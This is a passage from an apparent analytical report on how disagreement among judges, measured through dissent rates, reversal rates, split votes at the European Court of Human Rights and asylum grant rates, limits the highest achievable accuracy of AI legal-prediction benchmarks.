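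Judges conceal some disagreement, so the true D is probably higher than the recorded one, and the real ceiling could be well below the lower figure in each row. The upper figure is still useful because more disagreement can only reduce it. If 7.8% of published opinions drew a dissent, no system could expect to match one randomly chosen judge's vote in more than about 97.3% of all published opinions. If only one disagreement in three became a dissent, D would be 15.6% and the limit would drop to 91.5%, but nobody knows the real fraction.

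Larsen and Devins describe a trend that increases recorded dissent, in which some appeals judges now write separate opinions for a national audience. One judge released an 18-minute video dissent in which he disassembled firearms. A judge who enjoys dissenting will report disagreements that a colleague would have let pass, which brings the recorded dissent rate closer to the true rate of disagreement unless the judge dissents for show.

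### Unanimity at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has the opposite problem, because its justices dissent freely but its cases are far from typical. *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual count, lists 58 cases decided with full opinions in the term that began in October 2024. The justices agreed on both the result and the reasons in 19 cases, or 33%. In six more they agreed on the result, but at least one did not accept all the reasoning. The other 33, or 57%, had a dissent. News reports usually give a higher figure for unanimity because they look only at the result. The Washington Times (2025) put it at 42% for the same term, down from half two years earlier. In June 2026, with eight cases left in the term that began in October 2025, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported that 43% of the 50 decisions so far were unanimous, and noted that the last decisions of a term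 are rarely unanimous.

The share of cases with a dissent is a poor measure of how much the justices disagree, because it treats a case with one dissenter the same as a case with four. Individual votes are more informative. In the 58 cases, the justices cast 519 votes, of which 92 (17.7%) were dissents. A model that has to predict a randomly chosen justice's vote, without knowing which justice, could therefore match at most about 82% of the votes, even if it knew the outcome of every case in advance.

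A model given the justice's name could do much better, because much of the disagreement depends on which justices are involved. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the same opinion in 91% of cases, while Justices Clarence Thomas and Ketanji Brown Jackson did so in 45%.

The 82% figure does not carry over to ordinary legal questions. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only 68 of the 4,021 requests for review it considered that term, or 1.7%, and its preference for contested questions makes dissent more likely. Epstein and colleagues add that justices have more time to dissent, since they write eight to ten majority opinions a year against an average of 54 signed opinions for an appeals judge, and that no higher court can correct them. The Court's larger bench gives it more chances to produce a dissenter, but this explains little of the difference. If nine judges instead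 of three had voted independently in the appeals that gave the 2.6% rate, between 3.5% and 7.6% of those appeals would have had a dissent, compared with 57% at the Supreme Court. Most of the gap must therefore come from the choice of cases and the conditions that make it easier for justices to dissent, and the votes alone can't separate these two causes.

Votes on the result also don't show disagreement about reasons. Epstein and colleagues found that in 40.3% of Supreme Court cases between 1953 and 2008, at least one justice wrote a concurrence, agreeing with the result but adding or substituting other reasons. The share was 0.6% in their sample of published appeals opinions. A benchmark question about which side won has a higher ceiling than one about what rule the case established, and dissent rates help set the ceiling only for the first kind of question.

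### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) turned votes at the European Court of Human Rights into SV-ECHR, a dataset for testing AI models. The court decides whether member states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A committee of three judges hears cases covered by settled case law, a chamber of seven hears most others, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears some important ones. Judgments state the votes near the end in fairly regular wording, so Xu and colleagues could extract them automatically. They then added the votes to an existing collection of about 11,000 cases.

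An applicant can allege violations of several articles, and counting each article separately gave 17,604 pairs of a case and an article. The judges split on about 7% of these. In about 60% of the split chamber votes, a single judge dissented from the other six.

Treating every case as a chamber case gives a rough ceiling. In a six-to-one vote, 6 of the 21 pairs of judges disagree. In a five-to-two vote 10 pairs disagree, and in a four-to-three vote 12 do. D is then between 2.5% and 2.8%, and the ceiling for matching one judge's vote is between about 97% and 99%. As with American dissents, the true ceiling may be lower. Errors in the records matter about as much as split votes. Xu and colleagues found and corrected inconsistent information about the court's findings in roughly 2% of the training cases.

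They then trained a language model, LegalBERT, to read the facts and predict which of the alleged violations the court had found. It scored 68 out of 100 on a version of macro-F1 that focuses on the harder negative cases. It did worse on split votes, scoring 54, than on unanimous ones, where it scored 69. But the test set had 112 split pairs and 1,463 unanimous ones, so most of its mistakes were on questions that no judge had disputed. LegalBERT was a small model even in 2024, and its score doesn't indicate how well current systems would do. The result does show that a model can make many errors even where judges rarely record disagreement.

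Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model was unsure in the same cases as the judges. If six of seven judges found a violation, a model that matched the judges would give a probability of about 86%. On split votes, the model's probabilities differed from the judges' vote shares by an average of 41 percentage points. Training it on vote shares instead of verdicts reduced the gap by only 0.3 points. A standard correction for overconfidence reduced it to 28 points, but largely by pulling predictions towards the middle, and on unanimous votes the gap grew from 25 points to 37. Among split cases, a case's difficulty for the model had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how evenly the judges divided. The model had little chance to learn the difference between mild and serious disagreement because there were so few split votes and most were six to one.

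### Cases that feel hard

If votes hide disagreement, researchers might instead ask judges which cases they found difficult. Fischman (2021) notes in *How Many Cases Are Easy?* that many judges say only about one case in ten is truly hard. Using these answers to measure disagreement assumes that a case feels hard when the arguments are evenly balanced and other judges would split evenly.

Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia (*Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty*, *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2026) tested that assumption by having laypeople in one study and judges in another decide cases and rate their difficulty. In both groups, people in larger majorities found the cases easier, and people in smaller minorities found them harder. A judge who finds a case unusually hard may therefore be facing a question that most colleagues would answer easily, and vice versa.

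This may help explain the shortage of dissents. A judge who is alone in their view on a panel and finds the case hard has less reason to write separately than one who is sure of the answer. The studies didn't test this directly, because their finding concerns how participants rated cases, not how panels bargain.

One person's sense of difficulty is a poor estimate of p for an answer key. Suppose judges rate as "hard" one in ten of the cases they decide. A researcher who treated all of those cases as even splits would set the ceiling at 95%. If 95% of other judges would in fact agree with each other on them, the ceiling would be 99.5%, and many of the recorded answers in those cases would be the minority view. Lawyers who label benchmark questions may well behave the same way. Dropping a question because one lawyer marked it as hard could remove a question with a widely accepted answer. Asking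 two or three more lawyers would show whether the profession is divided or the first label was an outlier.

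## Reversal rates as a measure of disagreement

An appeal gives a case a second label, because a panel rules on the same dispute as the trial judge, using the same record. A reversal means the two rulings conflict, and an affirmance, which upholds the judgment, seems to mean they match. The trial judge doesn't sit on the panel, so appeals judges have less social reason to hide disagreement with the trial judge than with one another. The reversal rate therefore looks like a direct estimate of how often a second judge would give a different answer.

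The reversal rate would measure disagreement among judges if every judgment went to appeal, the panel decided each case afresh, and trial and appeals judges held the same mix of views. It would be slightly lower than the rate at which two trial judges disagree, because a panel's majority is more predictable than a single judge. If judges split 70 to 30 on a case, two trial judges would disagree 42% of the time, and a three-judge panel would reverse 38.6% of the time. The chance of a reversal still lies between m and 2m(1 − m), where m is the share of judges in the minority, so the formulas that turn D into a range for the ceiling also work with the reversal rate. With a reversal rate of 10%, the ceiling for an answer key made of trial rulings would be between 90% and 94.7%.

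Real appeals meet none of these conditions, and even the rate itself depends on how the courts count.

### What the federal courts count as a reversal

In the year to September 2025, the twelve regional appeals courts reversed 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. That rate excludes petitions that start in the appeals courts instead of coming from a lower court or an agency. The rate varies considerably depending on which of the remaining appeals a researcher includes.

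| Appeals counted | Number | Share that ended in reversal |
|---|---|---|
| All appeals that ended during the year | 36,989 | 4.6% |
| Appeals decided on the merits (the official rate) | 21,710 | 7.9% |
| Appeals that ended in affirmance or reversal | 16,342 | 10.5% |

The last row comes closest to comparing two labels on one case. The official rate also includes 2,738 dismissals and 2,226 rulings on whether a prisoner could appeal, and few of those contain a second judgment on the original decision.

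Partial reversals also complicate these rates. A panel may agree that a company broke a contract but throw out the damages. U.S. Courts counts such a decision as an affirmance, whereas *The Statistics* counts a Supreme Court decision of the same kind as a reversal. If one in ten federal affirmances contained a partial reversal, counting those as reversals would raise the 10.5% in the table to 19.4%. The published totals don't show how many affirmances contain one.

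An appeals court can reverse a ruling without deciding who should win the case. Trial judges often end a case early because they think the plaintiff's evidence is too weak to justify a trial. If the appeals court reverses, the plaintiff gets a trial and may still lose it. The reversal therefore provides a second label for whether the evidence justifies a trial, but not for who should win. A benchmark that records only which side won each ruling would wrongly treat the two rulings as opposite answers about who should win the case.

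Sometimes the law changes between the trial court's ruling and the appeal. Appeals courts usually apply the law in force when they decide, so a trial judge can answer correctly and still be reversed because of a later statute or precedent. In the term that began in October 2024, the Supreme Court vacated (cancelled) 73 lower-court rulings by brief order, according to *The Statistics*. Such orders typically tell the lower court to reconsider in light of a new decision. A benchmark that copied the original rulings would contain outdated answers, but these would not be evidence that two judges had disagreed.

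The federal figures for 2025 probably include an extreme example. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 153 of 176 criminal appeals (86.9%), while rates in the other circuits ranged from 2.7% to 16.8%. U.S. Courts gives no cause, but the most likely one is President Trump's January 2025 pardons of people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, many of whom had appeals pending in that court. Without the D.C. Circuit, the national reversal rate for criminal appeals falls from 7.5% to 5.4%.

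### Judgments that nobody appeals

Suppose a court issues 1,000 judgments, the losers appeal 200 of them, and the appeals court reverses 20. The reversal rate is 10%. But if every loser appealed, the appeals court could reverse anywhere from 2% of the judgments (if it upheld the other 800) to 82% (if it reversed them all). Studying the 200 appeals more closely can't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is entirely about the other 800.

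The range narrows if we assume that the judgments nobody appealed are at least as sound as the appealed ones, which is plausible because losers with strong arguments have more reason to pay for an appeal. The appeals court would then reverse at most 10% of the 800, for at most 100 reversals in all, and the range would be 2% to 10%. If the ideal conditions held in every other respect, the ceiling for the trial rulings would be between 90% and 99%.

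The assumption is reasonable on average, but it can fail. A tenant who wrongly loses $800 won't spend several thousand on an appeal. In the United States, prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so a benchmark made from criminal verdicts has no second label for acquitted defendants. Settlement is a bigger problem for the assumption, because a winner who knows that the judgment is vulnerable may accept less money if the loser drops the appeal. These settlements remove some of the weakest judgments before an appellate panel reviews them.

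Of the 40,411 federal appeals that ended in the year to September 2025, 14,442 (36%) ended without a ruling on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. Some settled, and others failed on procedural grounds such as missed deadlines. If 36% of the 200 appeals in the example ended this way, the 20 reversals would come from 128 decisions, a rate of 15.6%. That would leave 872 judgments unreviewed and widen the possible range to between 2% and 89%. Assuming that unreviewed judgments are at least as sound as reviewed ones would lower the upper end to 15.6%, but that assumption is least convincing for the cases that settled.

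The cost of appealing also affects comparisons between areas of law. Federal panels reversed 11.5% of private civil appeals, in which the parties usually pay their own lawyers, but only 4.7% of appeals over prisoners' petitions against state or private parties. Prisoners have less to lose by appealing, so they probably bring more weak appeals. The law also requires more deference in many of their cases. The lower reversal rate is therefore not good evidence that judges agree more about prisoners' petitions than about contracts.

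### A second look at random cases

Reviewing a random sample of cases, instead of those the losing party appeals, removes the selection problem. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide disputed claims for veterans' benefits, ran such a scheme for nearly 15 years. Staff attorneys checked a random 5 to 10% of the judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, studied the scheme's effects using almost 600,000 cases.

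Veterans who lost could still appeal to a specialist federal court. If the attorneys had been catching the errors that led this court to reverse, the court should have reversed fewer of the checked decisions. Ho and colleagues found that the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They concluded from internal records that the scheme probably failed by design, because the Board also used the checks to calculate its official accuracy rate, and finding more errors would have lowered that rate.

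The Board reported that 94% of its 2018 decisions were accurate, in a year when it raised its output by 62%. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), rejects the 94% figure. It is also a poor measure of agreement, because the reviewers had a narrower job than deciding each claim again. The Board's current checks look for types of error that the Board itself defines, according to GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress.

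A search for errors also misses disagreements in which neither decision is wrong. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs accepted that equally competent officials could often reach different decisions on the same evidence. The department did not measure how often this happened, and a score ceiling depends on that rate. The Board could have estimated it by giving the same random files to a second judge who hadn't seen the first decision.

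### Affirming without agreeing

Because panels defer to trial judges on many questions, the reversal rate can understate disagreement. Suppose a panel would have decided 20 of 100 cases differently, but 12 of those 20 depended on matters where the trial judge has wide latitude, such as the credibility of a witness or the length of an adjournment. If the panel defers on those 12 and reverses the other eight, the reversal rate is 8%, although the panel disagreed with the trial judge in 20% of cases.

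Panels also uphold judgments for reasons unrelated to whether the ruling was right. They may find an error but decide that it did not affect the result, or refuse to consider an argument because the lawyer failed to raise it at trial. Patricia Wald, then a federal appeals judge, said in 1984 that too many cases failed for the second reason, and blamed time and docket pressure.

If deference depends partly on how busy appeals judges are, the reversal rate should fall when their workload rises. Huang (2007), in *Measuring Judicial Discretion*, tested this using a surge in immigration appeals. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government sped up deportations, and tens of thousands of these appeals reached the federal appeals courts. Most went to the Second and Ninth Circuits, whose caseloads jumped by 40%. Immigration appeals bypass the trial courts, so the surge gave trial judges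 no reason to decide ordinary civil cases differently. Huang compared the outcomes of civil appeals in those two circuits with outcomes in the others over the same period.

Three years into the surge, the two courts' rate of reversing or remanding civil appeals was 4 to 7 percentage points lower than it would have been without the surge. The share of appeals they dismissed before a panel considered the merits was 6 to 7 points higher. The rate of reversal or remand also fell among appeals that reached a panel. Huang's draft is early, but *Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) cites the version published in 2011 for the same conclusion.

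On these estimates, at least four in every hundred civil appeals in those circuits would have ended differently in a quieter period, under the same law. A model that saw only the case file could not predict those changes. The lower reversal rate in the busy years would also have looked like greater agreement between appeals judges and trial judges, when appeals judges had only become less willing to intervene. Judge John Gibbons, whom Huang quotes, attributed an earlier fall in reversal rates partly to growing deference. Judge Ruggiero Aldisert warned that panels might affirm some cases because a reversal requires a long, researched opinion.

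Appellate review can be brief even in normal times. In the year to September 2025, panels decided 76.2% of appeals without hearing oral argument, according to U.S. Courts. Copus notes that staff attorneys make the initial decision and draft the opinion in many routine appeals. In those cases the second label may come from a staff attorney, with judges checking the work.

Researchers can reduce the effect of deferential review by using only appeals on pure questions of law, which panels decide afresh. U.S. Courts doesn't break its figures down by standard of review, so researchers would have to read the opinions to find these appeals. For other appeals, they can word the benchmark question to match the one the panel decided, such as "did the judge abuse their discretion by excluding this evidence?" rather than "should the judge have excluded it?".

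Copus proposes using past reversals to estimate, for each new ruling, how often the court has reversed similar ones. A machine-learning model bases each estimate on features such as the subject, the trial judge's identity and the text of the briefs. Copus treats rulings with very high or very low estimates as easy cases, and an estimate near 50% as a sign that the law is too unclear to produce agreement. Estimates for individual cases would help narrow the range for a ceiling. But the model is trained only on appealed cases, and an estimate near 50% can also mean that the model lacks a fact the judges knew.

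Low reversal rates also make it easy to score well at predicting appeal outcomes. Based on the official figures, a program that always predicted "not reversed" would be right about 92% of the time.

### The Supreme Court's choice of cases

At the Supreme Court, always guessing "overturned" would have been more accurate than always guessing "affirmed" in the term that began in October 2024. The Court decided 59 cases from lower courts with full opinions that term, according to *The Statistics*. It reversed in 31, vacated the ruling in 13 and affirmed in 15, so it overturned 75% of them. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, which counts cases slightly differently, gives an average reversal rate of 71.4% since 2007. The Texas Supreme Court, which also mostly chooses its cases, reversed in 75.8% of the 64 it heard in its 2025–2026 term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

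These figures come from cases the justices chose to hear, so they don't show that appeals courts are wrong three times out of four. The justices have little reason to use one of about 60 places a year on a ruling they think is right, unless they want to settle a conflict. Copus puts the share of circuit decisions that the Court reviews at 0.1%, which means ten reviews and seven or eight reversals for every 10,000 decisions. Even if the other 9,990 are at least as sound as those ten, the share of all decisions that the Court would overturn could be anything from under 0.1% to about 75%.

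Comparisons between circuits are even weaker because they rest on so few cases. That term, the Court overturned all eight of the Fourth Circuit rulings it reviewed with full opinions, and two of four from the Sixth. The Fourth Circuit decides about 2,400 appeals a year on the merits.

The reversal count also depends on which case the Court picks. The United States Law Week's *Toward A Better Understanding of USSC Decisions* (2011) found that 176 of the 465 cases the Court decided in its 2005 to 2010 terms involved a conflict between circuits, broadly defined. When the Court resolves a conflict, it rejects the view of every circuit on the losing side, but the count includes a reversal only if the case came from one of them. The article proposed a "full reversal rate" that also counts circuits whose rulings were not before the Court.

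The rate can also change when lower-court judges adapt or when the Court changes its procedures. In July 2026 Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reported that the justices had faulted circuit rulings less often in the term just ended. Attorneys attributed this to circuit judges learning what the conservative majority would accept. The change was small for the Fifth Circuit. The Court overturned eight of the eleven Fifth Circuit rulings it decided, according to The Texas Lawbook, compared with nine of twelve a term earlier. The Court also issued more summary reversals, which are short unsigned rulings without full briefing or argument. The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, counted eight partway through that term, two in the previous term and none in the term before that.

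### Training on rulings that no higher court reviewed

Anyone who builds a dataset from court rulings has to decide how to treat those that never reached a higher court. Most researchers use them as they stand. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tested an alternative on European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial. They took the rulings of the Grand Chamber, the court's highest authority, as the true answers and treated Chamber rulings as provisional, because the Grand Chamber might have decided those cases differently.

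The dataset contained 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases from 1968 to 2023. Steging and Zbiegień trained a language model, Longformer, to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. They trained on cases from before 2015, tested on later ones, and compared nine ways of handling the Chamber rulings. For each method, they trained seven models on different samples, each with equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

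The table gives average scores on the Matthews correlation coefficient, multiplied by 100. A perfect model scores 100 and guessing scores about zero. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the seven models.

| Treatment of Chamber rulings in training | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's result | −4.7 (6.1) | 14.4 (2.6) |
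| Leave out Chamber cases | 18.7 (20.0) | 0.1 (3.0) |
| Leave them out and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 23.1 (17.4) | 1.2 (6.8) |
| Copy the result of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5.5 (11.0) | 9.1 (6.6) |
| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | −5.9 (14.7) | 16.2 (4.4) |
| Use the share of judges who found a violation | 1.9 (17.3) | 14.5 (3.9) |
| Record a violation if any judge found one | 1.4 (19.2) | 11.6 (5.5) |
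| Record no violation if any judge voted against one | 3.9 (16.6) | 14.4 (3.1) |
| Keep only unanimous Chamber rulings | 1.3 (13.4) | 15.2 (3.7) |

The usual method, which keeps the Chamber's result, scored below zero on Grand Chamber cases, while the two methods that ignored Chamber rulings scored highest. With only 34 cases, these scores don't show that Chamber rulings are a poor guide to what the Grand Chamber would do. A model that guessed at random on that many cases would score above 34 or below −34 about one time in twenty, and every score in that column is well inside those limits. Averaging over seven models doesn't help much, because all seven were tested on the same cases. Reliably telling a true score of 23 from guessing would take about 150 test cases, which is most of the Grand Chamber rulings in the dataset.

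The results on the 871 Chamber cases are firmer, since guessing would rarely score above 7 or below −7. Models trained on Chamber rulings predicted other Chamber rulings a little better than chance. The two methods that trained without Chamber rulings did not, but they had only 116 training cases per model, compared with 1,376 in the samples of Chamber cases. Their failure may reflect the shortage of examples more than any difference between the Chamber and the Grand Chamber. Length also complicates the results, because Longformer could read only about 4,100 word fragments at a time and more than half of the Grand Chamber training cases were longer than that.

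Steging and Zbiegień present the experiment as an illustration, and its clearest result doesn't depend on the 34 cases. For one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when the training labels recorded a violation if at least one judge voted for one, and 0.02 when they required a unanimous vote. They found nothing unusual about the case that would explain the difference.

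Limiting the answer key to Grand Chamber rulings would give every case a final label but change which cases the benchmark contains. In the test set, the Grand Chamber found a violation in 47% of its cases and the Chambers in 70% of theirs. The Grand Chamber hears cases that a party or a Chamber has sent to it, so its rulings, like appeals from trial judgments, are not a random sample of the lower-level decisions.

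## Differences between judges who are assigned similar cases at random

Reversal rates are hard to interpret largely because losing parties choose which judgments to appeal. Where courts assign cases at random, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how often different judges grant similar claims, such as asylum claims. The comparison includes all the court's decisions, whether or not anyone appeals, and the judges decide alone, without pressure to agree with colleagues on a panel.

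Random assignment still gives each claim only one decision, so researchers can see how often each judge grants claims but not how two judges would decide the same claim. If two judges who each grant 50% of their claims were given the same claims, they might grant the same half and never disagree, grant opposite halves and always disagree, or decide at random. Their grant rates would be the same in all three cases.

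### How much the grant rates reveal

Fischman uses only two judges' rates to calculate limits on how often they disagree. The minimum is the difference between their rates. The maximum is the sum of their rates or 200% minus that sum, whichever is smaller.

The US Supreme Court provides a check, because its justices vote on the same cases. In the terms from 2000 to 2009, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted in the liberal direction 62% of the time and Justice Clarence Thomas 29%. Given those rates, they had to disagree in at least 33% of cases, if Ginsburg joined every one of Thomas's liberal votes, and could disagree in at most 91%, if they never cast a liberal vote in the same case. They actually disagreed in 41% of cases.

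The disagreement rate was above the minimum because Thomas voted liberal and Ginsburg conservative in 4% of cases. Each of these cases adds two disagreements to the count, the case itself and another in which Ginsburg alone must vote liberal to keep the gap at 33 points. The minimum equals the actual rate only if the judge who is stricter overall is never more lenient than the other in a particular case. The study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States found that assumption to be false.

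Fischman expects fewer reversals when the cases come from a single area of law and researchers code the outcomes sensibly. Judges who are less likely to side with employees in ordinary discrimination suits may be more likely to side with those who allege reverse discrimination. If researchers code both as "employee wins", the judges' rates move closer together and the minimum falls, although the judges disagree as much as before.

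Fischman measures a whole court's inconsistency by averaging the disagreement rate over every pair of judges. His example has seven judges who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. The average gap between their grant rates across the 21 pairs is 21%, which is the minimum inconsistency. The maximum is 50.5%, which occurs when the judges spread their grants as evenly as possible over the claims. The seven rates add up to 230%, so the average claim would get 2.3 votes to grant if all seven judges heard it. With an even spread, 70% of claims would get two votes and 30% would get three. Ten of the 21 pairs disagree on a two-vote claim and twelve on a three-vote claim, which gives a weighted average of 50.5%.

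An even spread seems unlikely, because it means that the judges as a group consider no claim stronger than another, but Fischman points out that settlement could produce something close to it. If parties settle the obvious wins and losses before they know who the judge will be, the cases left for trial may all have similar chances, even though the judges would have ranked the full set of disputes in the same order.

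### The highest score without the judge's name

Fischman uses these inequalities to compare judges with each other and with what the law requires. He does not discuss AI models, but the same reasoning sets a ceiling on their accuracy. Because cases are assigned at random, a judge-blind model, which isn't told who the judge is, will predict a grant in about the same share q of every judge's cases. If a judge grants a share p, the model's error rate on that judge's cases is at least the gap between p and q. For example, if the judge grants 60% of claims and the model predicts a grant in 30%, the model is wrong on at least 30% of that judge's claims, however well it analyzes the cases.

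The table applies this to the seven judges, for a model that approves 30% of claims and for one that approves 60%.

| Judge's grant rate | Fewest misses if the model says yes to 30% | Fewest misses if the model says yes to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 5% | 35% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 35% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 27.1% |

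No other rate does better than 30%, the median judge's rate. Raising the model's rate to 31% would bring it closer to three judges' rates and further from four. A judge-blind model can therefore expect to match at most 87.1% of this court's rulings. If the judges hear different numbers of cases, the median is weighted by caseload.

The grant rates set a slightly tighter limit than the disagreement rate because they reflect how strict each judge is as well as how far apart the judges are. With the correction for a small court, inconsistency of 21% allows a ceiling of up to 90%.

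The true ceiling could be much lower than 87.1%. If grants were spread evenly across the claims, each claim would win only two or three of the seven votes, so the best answer would always be no. That would score 67.1%, however much the model knew about the claims. The seven grant rates only narrow the ceiling to between 67.1% and 87.1%.

The right-hand column of the table also shows how a model can lose points for being correct. Suppose the law requires a grant in 60% of claims and only the most generous judge applies it properly. A model that gets every claim right would then score at most 72.9%, while one that copies the court's typical decisions could reach 87.1%.

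### Asylum claims in New York

US immigration courts decide asylum claims by people who say they face persecution at home. Within a given court and period, they assign most cases to judges at random, and they hear enough cases to produce reliable grant rates. Fischman analyzed 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants that the New York court decided in 2003. He used one nationality to make the judges' cases as similar as possible. He excluded claims raised as a defense to deportation because many of those applicants were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases randomly.

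Twenty-seven judges each decided at least 50 of these claims. One granted 89% and another 2%, and the other judges' grant rates were spread fairly evenly in between. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of claims. All the judges could have agreed on at most 16%.

Fischman also calculated that at least 20% of the decisions were wrong if every claim had one correct answer. This figure is the average distance between the judges' rates and the median, so it is also the minimum share of rulings that a model that isn't told which judge is deciding would get wrong. The ceiling on the model's accuracy is therefore about 80% at best, and could be little better than 50% if the judges agree no more often than chance would produce. These claims were also more likely to be contentious because an asylum officer had already turned them down and the applicants had no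 other legal status. Officers had presumably granted many of the strongest claims before any judge saw them.

Grant rates from small samples exaggerate these differences. Suppose 27 judges all have a true grant rate of 50% and each decides 90 claims. By luck alone, their recorded rates will differ from the median by about four points on average, and the calculation will give a ceiling of 96% when there should be no limit. Fischman corrected for this bias, though his dataset is large enough that the correction makes little difference. In a draft of the article, he noted a problem with the method used to calculate the confidence intervals, but added that sampling error seemed small compared with the uncertainty about overlap. According to Fischman's summary, the published version also claims to identify only a range of feasible values for inconsistency.

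How researchers code outcomes can matter more than sampling error. Some asylum applicants withdraw their claims or fail to appear, and many studies drop these cases because no judge ruled on the merits. Fischman found that applicants were more likely to give up when they drew a judge who rarely granted asylum. Dropping their claims would have removed more cases from strict judges than from generous ones and upset the balance that random assignment creates, so he counted them as refusals. A benchmark that contains only claims a judge granted or denied has the same flaw.

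The New York figures are more than twenty years old, but a 2025 analysis by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, summarized in Zambrano's *The Judge Variable* (2025), found that asylum grant rates varied widely with the judge, the date and the location of the court. The analysis also casts doubt on random assignment, because among six judges chosen for their very high or very low grant rates, the strict ones had received a disproportionate share of the cases brought by minors and LGBTQIA+ applicants. If a court steers certain claims to certain judges, part of the gap between judges reflects the claims, and a model could answer yes more often in one judge's cases than another's without knowing the judge. The limit of about 80% would then no longer follow from the grant rates.

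### Measuring the overlap between judges

Sorting cases by type can narrow the range of possible disagreement. Suppose two judges each grant half of their claims. Their overall grant rates are consistent with any level of disagreement, so the ceiling could be as high as 100%. But if one judge grants 80% of political claims and 20% of religious ones, and the other does the reverse, they must disagree at least 60% of the time within each group, and a judge-blind model can match at most 70% of their rulings. According to Fischman, sorting cases never widens the range, though it sometimes leaves it unchanged. The sorting has to rely on facts that were fixed before the court assigned the judge, which rules out categories the judge decides, such as "applicant not credible."

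Researchers could also measure directly how much judges' decisions overlap by asking several judges to decide the same written cases. Fischman notes the usual objections that no lawyers argue these cases, the judges don't have to write reasons, and nobody suffers from a careless answer.

Courts that consider a case twice provide real decisions instead. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) studies the Federal Court of Canada, where people refused refugee status can ask for a review. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the claim goes to a full hearing before another judge, who applies similar criteria. The court assigns judges more or less at random at both stages.

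The second judge's rulings help show how reliable the first judge's choices were. Suppose two first-stage judges each let through 100 of 1,000 similar claimants, and 60 of one judge's group succeed at the hearing but only 30 of the other's. The judge with 60 successes must have been better at picking out claims that colleagues would also find strong. Norris used this comparison to build a statistical model that estimates how strict and how consistent each judge is.

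Norris estimates that judges who approve the same share of claimants still disagree on 13.2% of them. That is a lot, given how rare approvals are. An equally strict colleague would reject 57.6% of the average judge's approvals. Together, these figures imply that judges approve roughly 11.5% of claimants. Two judges who each picked 11.5% of claimants at random would disagree on about 20%, so the actual judges were closer to random selection than to complete agreement.

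For judges like these, a ceiling based on grant rates is far too high. Two equally strict judges have the same grant rate, so the rates would allow a ceiling of 100%, but the 13.2% disagreement rate lowers it to 92.9%. A program that rejected everyone would already score about 88.5%, less than five points below that limit, even though the judges disagree about most of the people they would let through. A benchmark of such decisions that reported only accuracy would therefore have a high ceiling but barely separate good models from useless ones.

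Norris's estimates depend on the simplifying assumption that a single number captures the strength of each claim. If second-stage judges care about different qualities from first-stage judges, some of the apparent inconsistency comes from that difference. The estimates did correlate with refugee lawyers' opinions of the judges' ability. Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and less experienced judges were less consistent when their workload was heavy. An answer key made by newly appointed judges in a busy year would therefore have a lower ceiling than one made by veterans.

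Disagreement varies widely on appeals panels, where several judges do vote on the same case. In his later article on easy cases, Fischman assumes that reasonable judges should not disagree when a case is easy, so frequent disagreement means that many cases are hard, that judges make many clear errors, or both. He found widespread disagreement in asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit. Votes on labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, were consistent with a court where 90% of cases are easy and 1% of decisions are clear errors. With those figures, a model that got every easy case right would match a judge's vote at least 94% of the time, even if judges split evenly on the hard cases. Panel members confer before they vote, so the true figure could be lower. But the two sets of cases differ enough to rule out using a ceiling from one area of law in another.

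### Adding the judge's name

A model that knows which judge will decide a case is not limited by the judge-blind ceiling. The seven-judge court shows how much knowing the judge could raise the ceiling.

| What the model knows | Best expected score |
|---|---|
| The court's overall grant rate | 67.1% |
| The judge's name and grant rate | 70% |
| Everything about the case | 67.1% to 87.1% |
| Everything about the case and how this judge decides | Up to 100% |

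A model given only the judge's name predicts each judge's more common answer. It scores 90% on the judge who grants 10% of claims and 50% on the one who grants half, for an average of 70%. The name alone adds little because six of the seven judges refuse at least half of their claims, so always predicting refusal works equally well for those six. When a model also has the case and uses both perfectly, the name adds at least 12.9 points.

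Knowing the judge's name helped far more in predicting decisions in the New York asylum court. If the judges' rates were spread evenly between 2% and 89%, which is close to what Fischman found, a model that ignored the claims and gave each judge's usual answer would be right about 72% of the time. A model that understood asylum law and every file perfectly, but didn't know which judge was deciding, could not expect to be right more than about 80% of the time, and might well do worse than the model that used only the judge's usual answer.

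The 100% in the table rests on the assumption that a judge would always decide the same case the same way. Norris's evidence suggests that much of the disagreement among Canadian judges came from misjudgments of particular claims, and less from settled differences in outlook. Knowing a judge's name can help predict the effects of outlook but not these misjudgments, so in that court it might raise the ceiling only slightly.

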